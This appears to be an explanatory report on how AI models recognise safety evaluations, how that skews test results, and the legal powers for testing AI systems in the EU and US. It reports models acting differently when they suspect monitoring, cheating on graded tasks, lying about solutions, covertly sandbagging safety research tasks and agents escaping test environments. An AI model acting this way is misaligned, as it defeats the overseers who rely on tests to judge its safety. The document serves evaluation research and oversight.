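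Making an audit more realistic can also make it stray from what it is meant to test. Most real conversations contain no opportunity for sabotage, so removing that opportunity is an easy way to make a scenario look real. For GPT-5.5, the score for how well the audits stuck to the intended test fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was smaller for the other models, and realism still improved in the audits that stayed on topic.

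A second method, for coding tests, is to run the model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt and tool descriptions are real. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but no other model got above 3%. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model. Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 mundane tasks from real Claude Code sessions to check whether the alarming scenarios were what made the tests recognisable. Even on these tasks, neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so the simulated surroundings cause much of the problem.

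They also describe a compromise called LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds a test prompt at the end. Only that final message is invented, though it may still be out of place.

### Measuring recognition on a new test

A model's recognition rate on a test means little without the rate at which it mistakes comparable real use for a test. If it labels 95% of a set of coding tests as tests, it may have recognised them, or it may label most coding requests that way. The tester should therefore measure both rates and publish them next to the safety result.

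1. For each test case, find a real conversation with a similar task, format, length and set of tools, preferably from the same family of models. If only public conversations are available, say so.
2. Have the model being tested write the responses in both sets, with the same system prompt and settings.
3. In a fresh session, ask the model whether each transcript is a test, using several differently worded questions. Choose the wording on a separate batch of transcripts.
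4. Search the model's original reasoning in both sets for verbalised awareness and metagaming. Have people check a sample of what the search flags, and also a sample of what it doesn't.
5. If the developer gives access to activations, train a probe on prompts in which format and purpose vary independently.
6. Report the rates for both sets, the AUROC, the questions used and how much of the reasoning was visible.

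Matching can change the result considerably. Suppose a model labels 190 of 200 tests as tests, but only 10 of 200 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use, giving an AUROC of 0.95. If it also labels 60 of 200 matched conversations as tests, the AUROC against those is 0.825, and part of the apparent recognition was a response to the type of task. The tester should also report the result for the random sample, because it shows how much the test differs from ordinary use. With 200 transcripts in each set, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.06.

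Two hundred conversations are far too few to measure verbalised awareness in real use. Williams and colleagues found it in 0.018% of such conversations, and at that rate a tester would need about 17,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one example. About 250 transcripts would be enough at 1.2%, the lowest rate they found in alignment tests. A smaller study can still show that the model mentions being tested much more often in the tests than in real use. If it finds no such remarks in either set, the tester should report the upper limit from the rule of three and not describe the model as unaware.

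## Measuring whether a model behaves differently when tested

How misleading a test result is depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. If a model recognises every test but treats the test cases exactly as it treats customers, recognising them doesn't make the result misleading.

Suppose a model fails in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.2% when it does. It suspects a test in 90% of test cases and in 5% of real tasks.

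failure rate in the test = (0.90 × 0.2%) + (0.10 × 2%) = 0.38%

failure rate in use = (0.05 × 0.2%) + (0.95 × 2%) = 1.91%

The product fails five times as often as the test indicates, even if the grader makes no mistakes and the test cases match real ones in every other way.

### The general formula

If the model suspects a test in a share s of cases, and fails at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't, then

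overall failure rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Applying this to the test and to real use, and subtracting one from the other, gives the error:

rate in use − rate in test = (s in test − s in use) × (b − a)

In the example, the error is 0.85 × 1.8, or 1.53 percentage points. It disappears if either factor is zero. A tester can try to reduce the first factor by making the test more realistic, and the developer can try to reduce the second by training the model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

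A test can overstate or understate how often a model fails in real use. Models usually suspect tests more often than real tasks, so the first factor is usually positive, but b − a can be negative. If the model in the example failed 2% of the time when it suspected a test and 0.2% when it didn't, its failure rate would be 1.82% in the test and 0.29% in real use, so the test would overstate the rate about six times.

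When suspicion makes a model more careful, the tester can calculate the largest possible error. If the model suspects a test in a share s of cases and fails at rate b in the rest, those other cases contribute (1 − s) × b to the test's failure rate, so b can't be higher than that rate divided by (1 − s). A test with no failures is also weaker evidence, because the model may never fail when it suspects a test, and then only the cases where it doesn't suspect one are informative. The table shows both effects.

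| Test cases in which the model suspects a test | Most that failures in use can exceed the test result | Highest failure rate compatible with 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No excess | 0.6% |
| 43% | 1.8 times | 1.0% |
| 57% | 2.3 times | 1.4% |
| 84% | 6 times | 3.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.8% |
| 99% | 100 times | 45% |

A tester who knows in which cases the model suspected a test can correct the result by estimating a and b separately and weighting each by how often its kind of case occurs in real use. In the example, the model would suspect nothing in about 500 of 5,000 test cases and would fail about ten of those 500. The corrected estimate would be about 1.9%, give or take 1.2 percentage points.

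But a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to when it suspected a test. If the model mentions only half of its suspicions, it will still have suspected a test in most of the cases where it mentions none. The corrected estimate will then be 0.52%, hardly better than the uncorrected 0.38%. The correction also assumes that cases that arouse suspicion are no harder than the others. A scenario with an obvious opportunity to misbehave probably arouses more suspicion than most, and might also produce more failures if the model believed it was real.

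### OpenAI's comparison with real use

OpenAI has published the most direct measurement of this error. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety evaluation with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. It focuses on agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide how to respond.

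Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether agents respect warnings, which compared test cases with real ones from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave well when tested and badly afterwards.

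The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But Hsu and Arnesen found that behaviour was more closely related to the purpose a model inferred for the test than to whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

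In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. An unexpected warning in a file can look much like a prompt injection, so a model that thinks the examiner wants it to resist injections will tend to ignore the warning and fail the test.

If these rates held for every model, a model that always guessed injection would score 38.5 points lower than one that always guessed correctly. That difference is slightly more than the largest gap between test and use, so wrong guesses could in principle explain the whole gap. Hsu and Arnesen also report that the models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps.

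These are only correlations, and models may have guessed wrongly most often in the hardest cases. Hsu and Arnesen therefore experimentally varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect test scores.

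The finding that a general announcement changed little is weaker than it looks, because the models already mentioned an evaluation in most test cases. If a model suspects a test 84% of the time without an announcement, the announcement can raise suspicion only in the other 16% of cases. A 20-point change in those cases would move the overall result by only about 3 points. Testing the announcement would be more informative in replays of real conversations, where suspicion is low without it.

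Hsu and Arnesen's experiment also doesn't prove that wrong guesses caused the gap with real use. The test cases only approximately matched the Codex cases, and the warnings in the test may have been vaguer or harder to obey. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of problem "eval-deployment mismatch". In its example, a model believes it is really setting up a company's security systems, so awareness plays no part, but the test still misleads because the developer later uses the model in a different set-up. A researcher could separate the two explanations by copying the wording of warnings from Codex into the test and seeing how much of the gap remained.

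The test is still useful despite the gap, because its ranking of the models partly carried over to real use, as OpenAI noted. But with only six models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. And because the gap differed by up to 27 points between models, one model could lead another by 20 points on the test and still do worse in use. A large lead on the test is therefore some evidence that a model will do better in use, but a small lead is very little.

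The formula with two groups, suspicious and unsuspicious, is too simple for results like these. A tester needs a separate group for each thing the model might believe, such as "this is real", "this is a test of obedience" and "this is a test of security", each with its own share of cases and failure rate. The overall failure rate is the sum of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares, as it is for different kinds of conversation.

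*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The study sorted the remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning into those about a test of its ability to follow instructions and those about a test of its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when the remarks were about ability. A tester who measures only whether the model suspects a test would combine two groups of responses with very different compliance rates.

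Training can produce an even sharper split between behavior on graded and ungraded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the normal model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would help if the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would therefore greatly overstate how badly this model behaves in ordinary conversation, while a test without one would miss how it behaves on graded work. Because Anthropic built the model to be bad, the experiment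 is evidence that such a split can occur, but not that released models have one.

### When awareness makes a model look safer

Earlier experiments found more support for the worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to use to recognise tests. The model then recognised tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «κλέβει» στα τεστ*. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour.

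The method, called steering, is much like the one Heidari and colleagues used when they added their probe's direction to a model's activations. Steering can disturb computations unrelated to tests, so researchers need to repeat the experiment with random directions. When Nayan and colleagues did this, steering along a test-related direction changed behaviour on three other tasks, while steering along random directions did not.

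In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering models towards or away from test awareness changed how readily they complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so these results cannot be used to correct a current product's score.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a more recent, small experiment that used a honeypot, an artificial task with a tempting shortcut. When peralice added one line to the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).

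The change in Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a single environment that peralice chose because it seemed likely to be revealing, and peralice calls the work "very tentative". The model may also be less honest than its scores suggest. It cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of such honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. On closer reading, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had also lied about its solutions, so convincingly that the grader's correct flags at first looked like false alarms.

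This appears to contradict Hsu and Arnesen, whose models barely reacted to being told they were in an evaluation. One possible explanation is that peralice's line also included what the benchmark measured. "Agent behaviour" is a strong hint that someone is checking for cheating, so the line's effect may have been closer to that of naming the correct objective. The two studies also used different companies' models. Testing both kinds of announcement on the same models would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

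Nayan and colleagues' experiments show why a study that tells models they are being tested also needs a comparison statement. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with various framings, and another model judged the answers. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Both statements may simply have made the request seem more serious. Without the second one, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole drop from 18.0% to 13.2% to test awareness.

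Describing a situation as hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models. For example, it raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 points. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 16.5% of requests framed as real but only 10.7% of the same requests framed as hypothetical. Its compliance rate hardly changed, however, because ambiguous answers replaced the refusals. A tester who counted only refusals would therefore have seen a safety problem that barely showed up in the compliance rate.

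The results also depended on the grader. Across 140 combinations of model and framing, grading with the judge model gave 21 statistically significant effects, while a simple keyword search gave one. Nayan and colleagues sent the same harmless prompts twice and got compliance rates within one percentage point of each other, so the large effects are unlikely to be noise from the testing set-up.

The effect of monitoring also depends on which value a model must give up to follow a rule. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India made ten models choose between following a rule and expressing one of 32 values, such as sympathy or autonomy. On average, the models followed the rule more often when a cue said that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage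 points depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps came from particular pairings of model and value, so a model that behaves consistently on one subject may react strongly to monitoring on another. The researchers worded the rules differently for each value, which may explain some of this variation, and the two-option dilemmas differ greatly from ordinary use.

### Checking a test for this effect

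A tester can look for the effect without access to the model's activations by running each case in several versions:

- the original
- the original with an irrelevant line of similar length
- the original with a line that says it is a test and correctly states the purpose
- the original with a line that says it is a test and states a plausible but wrong purpose.

If all four versions give about the same failure rate, the model's beliefs about the test probably don't matter much. If the last two differ from each other, the score depends partly on the model's beliefs about what the examiner wants, and the tester should publish the range of scores instead of a single number. When success rates are near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 390 cases per version, or fewer if every version uses the same cases. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 0.2% one would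 require about 520 per version.

The system prompt can also affect a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) eliminated this awareness even in capable open models. A tester who added such instructions to make the model's reasoning easier to read should rerun the test without them, unless the released product also contains them.

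None of this shows how the model behaves when it believes a case is real. The tester can tell the model that a case is a test, but insisting that it isn't one may well make the model more suspicious. To find out how the model behaves when it believes a case is real, the tester needs cases from real use.

### The limit on testing by inputs and outputs

Srivastava (2026), in the February preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how wrong a test can be if a model's bad behaviour depends on a cue that is rare in tests but common in use. The cue need not involve whether the model knows it is being tested. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather but driven where it snows.

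Suppose the cue appears in a share ε of test cases and in a much larger share δ of real ones. Without the cue, a safe model and an unsafe one respond identically. With it, the unsafe model causes more harm, by an amount L on a scale from 0 to 1. For a tester who draws m random test cases and sees only the responses, Srivastava proves that the average error in the estimated risk, for the worst such pair of models, is at least

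(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

The last part is the probability that none of the m cases contains the cue, the same expression that leads to the rule of three. If the cue appears in 1 test case in 100,000, a test of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of missing it. If the cue also appears in 10% of real cases, and the unsafe model always causes harm in those cases, the bound is about 2.3 percentage points.

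When no test case contains the cue, the results are the same whether the true failure rate is 0% or 10%. If the two rates are equally likely, any estimate between them will be wrong by 5 points on average. Srivastava's formula allows for only half that error, so it is cautious. The tester would need about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including the cue at least once.

The proof assumes that the tester has no access to cases from real use. Sampling or replaying real conversations provides that access, so the cue appears as often in the test as in real use. If the cue appears in 10% of real cases, the tester would need only about 30 cases for a 95% chance of including it. Replays reintroduce the problem only where they fail to imitate real use, for example when simulated tools give inconsistent answers that no real tool would give.

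Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each new case after seeing earlier responses. The limit for that tester is (ε × L / 4) × (1 − mε), which depends on how often the cue appears in tests but not on how often it appears in use. With the numbers above, it falls to a negligible 0.0002 percentage points or so. To keep the larger error, Srivastava has to assume that nobody without a secret key could find or recreate the cue in any practical amount of time. An attacker might plant a back door with such a cue, but a tester can much more easily copy ordinary signs of real use, such as typing mistakes and messy files.

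The proof also does not show that any actual model is built this way. Its assumption that the two models respond identically without the cue is extreme, and real models seem to be less consistent. For example, Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut in 7% of attempts after reading that it was in a benchmark.

The result is still a useful warning that artificial tests can miss misbehaviour. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of common test transcripts as tests, so it mistook at most about 1 in 90 for real use. If a model with that ability misbehaved only when it took a case for real, and then only 2% of the time, a tester would need at least 13,600 artificial cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model recognised every artificial case as a test, no number of cases would reveal the misbehaviour.

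Srivastava concludes that testers sometimes need other safeguards, such as looking inside the model, and calculates how many samples a tester with a probe would need. The comparison with ordinary testing isn't entirely fair, because only the tester with the probe is allowed to use cases from real use. By a standard formula, a tester without a probe can estimate the overall failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, by grading about 18,000 random responses from real use. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from access to real cases. A probe is more valuable when nobody has such cases, as with a new kind of agent.

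### How often an assessment would catch a misaligned model

A developer usually assesses a new model with many tests, and the public sees a judgement that the model is acceptably safe. That judgement is more reliable the more often the assessment would have identified an unsafe model.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous tendency, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would reveal the tendency nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would reveal it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 7%. A developer that wants others to rely on a clean result therefore has to give some evidence of how often the assessment would reveal the tendency.

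Figures on awareness alone don't measure whether a model behaves differently when tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher meaning that awareness affected a specific choice.

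This goes further than searching the reasoning for remarks about tests, because it tries to establish whether awareness changed the model's behaviour. But cheema rightly objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of which way the behaviour changed or by how much. If awareness prevented every failure in the 43% of transcripts where it mattered, and those transcripts would otherwise have failed as often as the rest, failures in use could be up to 1.8 times as common as in the audit. If awareness made the model behave worse, they could be much rarer. The 43% figure is compatible with both cases, which call for opposite decisions.

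In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may be aware of tests more consistently than researchers believe, which could weaken behavioural tests as evidence about alignment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also says its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. It has started building scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure around them, but intends to maintain other arguments for safety alongside these tests. That is sensible as long as those arguments don't rest on the same tests. Monitoring, for example, may not be fully independent, since Anthropic also says models may understand how it monitors them better than researchers think.

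The best way to estimate a catch rate is to run the whole assessment on models with known faults, without telling the assessors which models are faulty. The set of faults has to be varied. An assessment without visible graders, for example, would probably have passed Hacker Opus. The number of faulty models also matters, because even if assessors catch ten out of ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so the estimated catch rate is probably too high for real faults.

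*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the field, argues that without countermeasures, a model's awareness of being tested compromises the conclusions people draw from tests. This seems right for claims about how often a model fails, but it is too sweeping for comparisons between models, since OpenAI's test seems to have ranked models usefully despite a gap of up to 37 points.

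Capability tests have a different weakness, which is that a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might sandbag, either because someone has instructed it to or because a low score would make its release more likely or its monitoring lighter. Anthropic's risk report treats both as possible. A low score could then mean that the model can't do the task or that it is holding back. Models can also hold back without any sign of a plan. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on tasks framed as safety research. Testers should compare a low score with the model's results on equally difficult tasks that don't look dangerous. If the model does much worse only on the dangerous-looking tasks, testers shouldn't report the low score as the limit of its ability.

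## Who may test an AI system without notice

Anyone with an account can question a released chatbot without telling its developer. But testing an unreleased model, reading a product's internal logs or inspecting an AI company's offices requires the developer's permission or a legal power. The European Union has such powers, including one to buy and test products under a false name, but it doesn't seem to have used them on an AI product yet. In the United States, access beyond an ordinary account still depends mostly on the developer's consent.

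### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act treats a model separately from the products that run on it. GPT-5.4, for example, is a general-purpose model, while ChatGPT is an AI system that uses it.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is meeting its obligations, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert. In either case, it must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

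These evaluators can see far more than most outside testers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. If the logging is really off, the Commission can safely reuse its secret questions.

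An Article 92 evaluation can't be a complete surprise, because the request for access has to state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing. Before sending the request, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. Neither text sets a minimum deadline, so the Commission could in principle demand access within days. Once the request arrives, the developer knows who is testing the model and why, though it doesn't have to be told the test cases.

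Under the new powers, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission must first give the developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach. In extreme cases it can also recall models, according to a Commission spokesman quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

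The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but so far it seems to have only requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says 24 August. Some of the requests covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.

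In early November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. That gives the Commission good reason to run its own tests, but Virkkunen said only that investigations were possible and that requests for information always come first.

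It isn't clear how far the Act applies before a model is released. Stan says the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that experts therefore doubted it covered the escapes. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model broke out of a test and affected the EU market. This matters for safety testing because a developer could use the same exclusion to resist an evaluation of a model it hasn't released.

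### Unannounced inspections and false names

For AI products, the Act borrows powers from the EU's general rules on product inspection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to give their inspectors the power to:

- make unannounced on-site inspections
- enter business premises to look for evidence
- acquire products under a cover identity, then inspect and reverse-engineer them.

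The European Commission's *Article 74* extends these rules to AI systems and lets authorities carry out inspections and undercover purchases remotely. On a plain reading, an official could, without warning the developer, subscribe to a chatbot under a false name, ask it thousands of ordinary questions and use the answers as evidence.

Who may test an AI system without notice depends on the product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems that run on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT, and for those built into very large online platforms or search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert, this has applied since 2 August 2026. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as an online shop's assistant that runs on another company's model. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*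 lists exceptions to the AI Office's sole responsibility, including systems used in law enforcement, border control, the courts and some financial services.

The AI Office's right to test in secret is less clear than a national authority's. Article 75a, a recent addition to the Act, refers to the full list of inspection powers in the 2019 regulation, which includes undercover purchases (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). But its paragraph on inspections directly names only unannounced inspections and entry to premises (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*). It also requires the AI Office to tell the developer the investigation's subject and purpose when it conducts an inspection.

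That is compatible with a surprise visit, because inspectors can explain themselves when they arrive. It is harder to reconcile with a secret test through an ordinary account. The AI Office could reasonably argue that it can test ChatGPT this way, because the same paragraph cites the rule that lets authorities make undercover purchases remotely, but OpenAI's lawyers could also reasonably argue that it can't.

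National authorities have limits too. They must act proportionately, and a member state can require them to get a court's approval first. For high-risk systems, they can see the documentation and the data the developer used for training and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and if other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

If a test uncovers a breach, the authority can order the company to correct it. If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict the product or have it withdrawn or recalled. Except in urgent cases, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority takes a measure. The company therefore gets warning of the sanction but not of the test. It could easily rewrite a system prompt in that time, so the authority needs complete records of the original answers.

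A surprise test also needs a legal standard, and the AI Act sets no maximum rate of flattery or bad medical advice. But the 2019 regulation also lets authorities act against a product that is "liable to compromise the health or safety of users" in intended or foreseeable use. A chatbot that regularly told people to stop taking their medicine could plausibly meet that description even if it broke no more specific rule. No authority seems to have made this argument about a chatbot or announced an undercover test of one.

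### American audits and the White House accord

American states have focused on audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so developers will know roughly when each audit is coming, although an auditor could keep the test cases secret.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, mostly concern who checks AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify them, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it doesn't determine how much notice a developer gets before an audit.

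The Associated Press reported that the accord President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and an outside auditor for each company. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to force a company to grant access. Neither the accord nor any of the three state measures appears to require surprise tests.

American officials can still test a chatbot by posing as customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has used undercover shoppers in other industries, for example to check whether stores would sell violent video games to children. Officials who tried this with a chatbot would see only its answers, but answers to ordinary questions are most of what they need to measure routine failures.

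### Access that developers choose to give

Before a release, government institutes and outside evaluators mostly need an invitation to test a system. The table shows some of the published access periods that miclchen collected. An AI model did most of the research, and a person spot-checked it.

| Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of testing |
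| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 just meet that minimum, and the other periods in the table fall well short. Many companies publish no dates, so these periods may not be typical.

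A week is long enough to run thousands of prepared questions but may be too short to investigate an odd result or build a new experiment. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

Voluntary testers have only the access their agreement allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers usually negotiate each agreement separately, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of a test. The developer also decides what happens if its model fails. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies included conditions for stopping a release. All twelve expressed some intention to arrange oversight,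 but that doesn't give an outside tester the right to block a release.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company over a long period. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would match this, according to the news agency ANI. The value of this promised access depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, speak to staff in private and publish their findings without the company's approval. An evaluator who can do all three can follow up a suspicion whenever it arises, unlike someone who visits for only a week.

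### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
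| 2 | Months or more | Samples of logs, incident records, wider interviews and some of the model's internals | Problems outside the sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Ideally, no important deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

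The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments start soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The second level would already counter several tricks developers could use to prepare for a test. Auditors would repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, which could show that it had published only its best results. They would also compare statistical "signatures" of the tested and released models to check that customers get the version the auditors examined.

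At the fourth level, auditors would destroy samples of the hardware to check for tampering. They would also offer rewards to employees who reported computing power that the company had hidden. The aim is to make the results reliable enough to support an international treaty.

The higher audit levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* need more auditors for longer, take up more of the company's time and expose more of its secrets, though the paper doesn't estimate what each level would cost. Anyone who can copy a model's weights could also leak them, so a badly protected audit might create a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements.

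Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors could cause the same problem as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models or could sell audits, so they may benefit if the idea is widely adopted. That is a reason to check their recommendations carefully, but they are also the people most likely to know what a tester needs to see.

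Audits would also be collaborative, and companies could fix problems before the results came out. This is good for users, but readers of a report that describes only the repaired product wouldn't learn how often it failed before the auditors arrived, so auditors should publish their original findings as well. Even an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when the conditions it was based on change.

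The scheme's main weakness for finding routine failures is that it includes unannounced inspections only at level four. That level makes sense for surprise visits to data centres, which need extensive access and preparation. But a surprise test of a released chatbot needs little more than some accounts and a good set of questions, so auditors could add one to a level-one audit today.

### What an outsider can do with an ordinary account

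An outsider with an ordinary account can test the same product other customers use, with its filters and system prompt in place, but usually can't see the model's full reasoning or find out exactly which version produced an answer. A failed test has no automatic consequence beyond publicity. In the EU, though, authorities can open investigations on their own initiative and use any information as evidence, whatever its format, so a well-documented outside test could lead to an official one.

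Terms of service typically forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, reverse-engineering the product or automatically collecting answers from the chat website. A test for routine failures can avoid breaking the first two rules because it consists of ordinary questions, but the ban on automatic collection is more of a problem. Developers sell automated access through an API (a connection for other software), but the model behind it may lack the chatbot's system prompt and filters, so its failure rate may differ.

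The tester can respect the ban by having people type the questions. At two minutes each, 3,000 questions would take 100 hours, or five hours each for 20 volunteers. A university or a consumer group could manage that, but repeating it every week would be hard. Comparing two low failure rates can take tens of thousands of questions, which would be impractical to type by hand.

A tester who breaks the terms of service may lose their account halfway through the test, leaving an incomplete sample. The developer could also sue for breach of contract or, in some cases, accuse the tester of unauthorised access to its computers. Even an unlikely lawsuit can deter a small research group that can't afford a lawyer.

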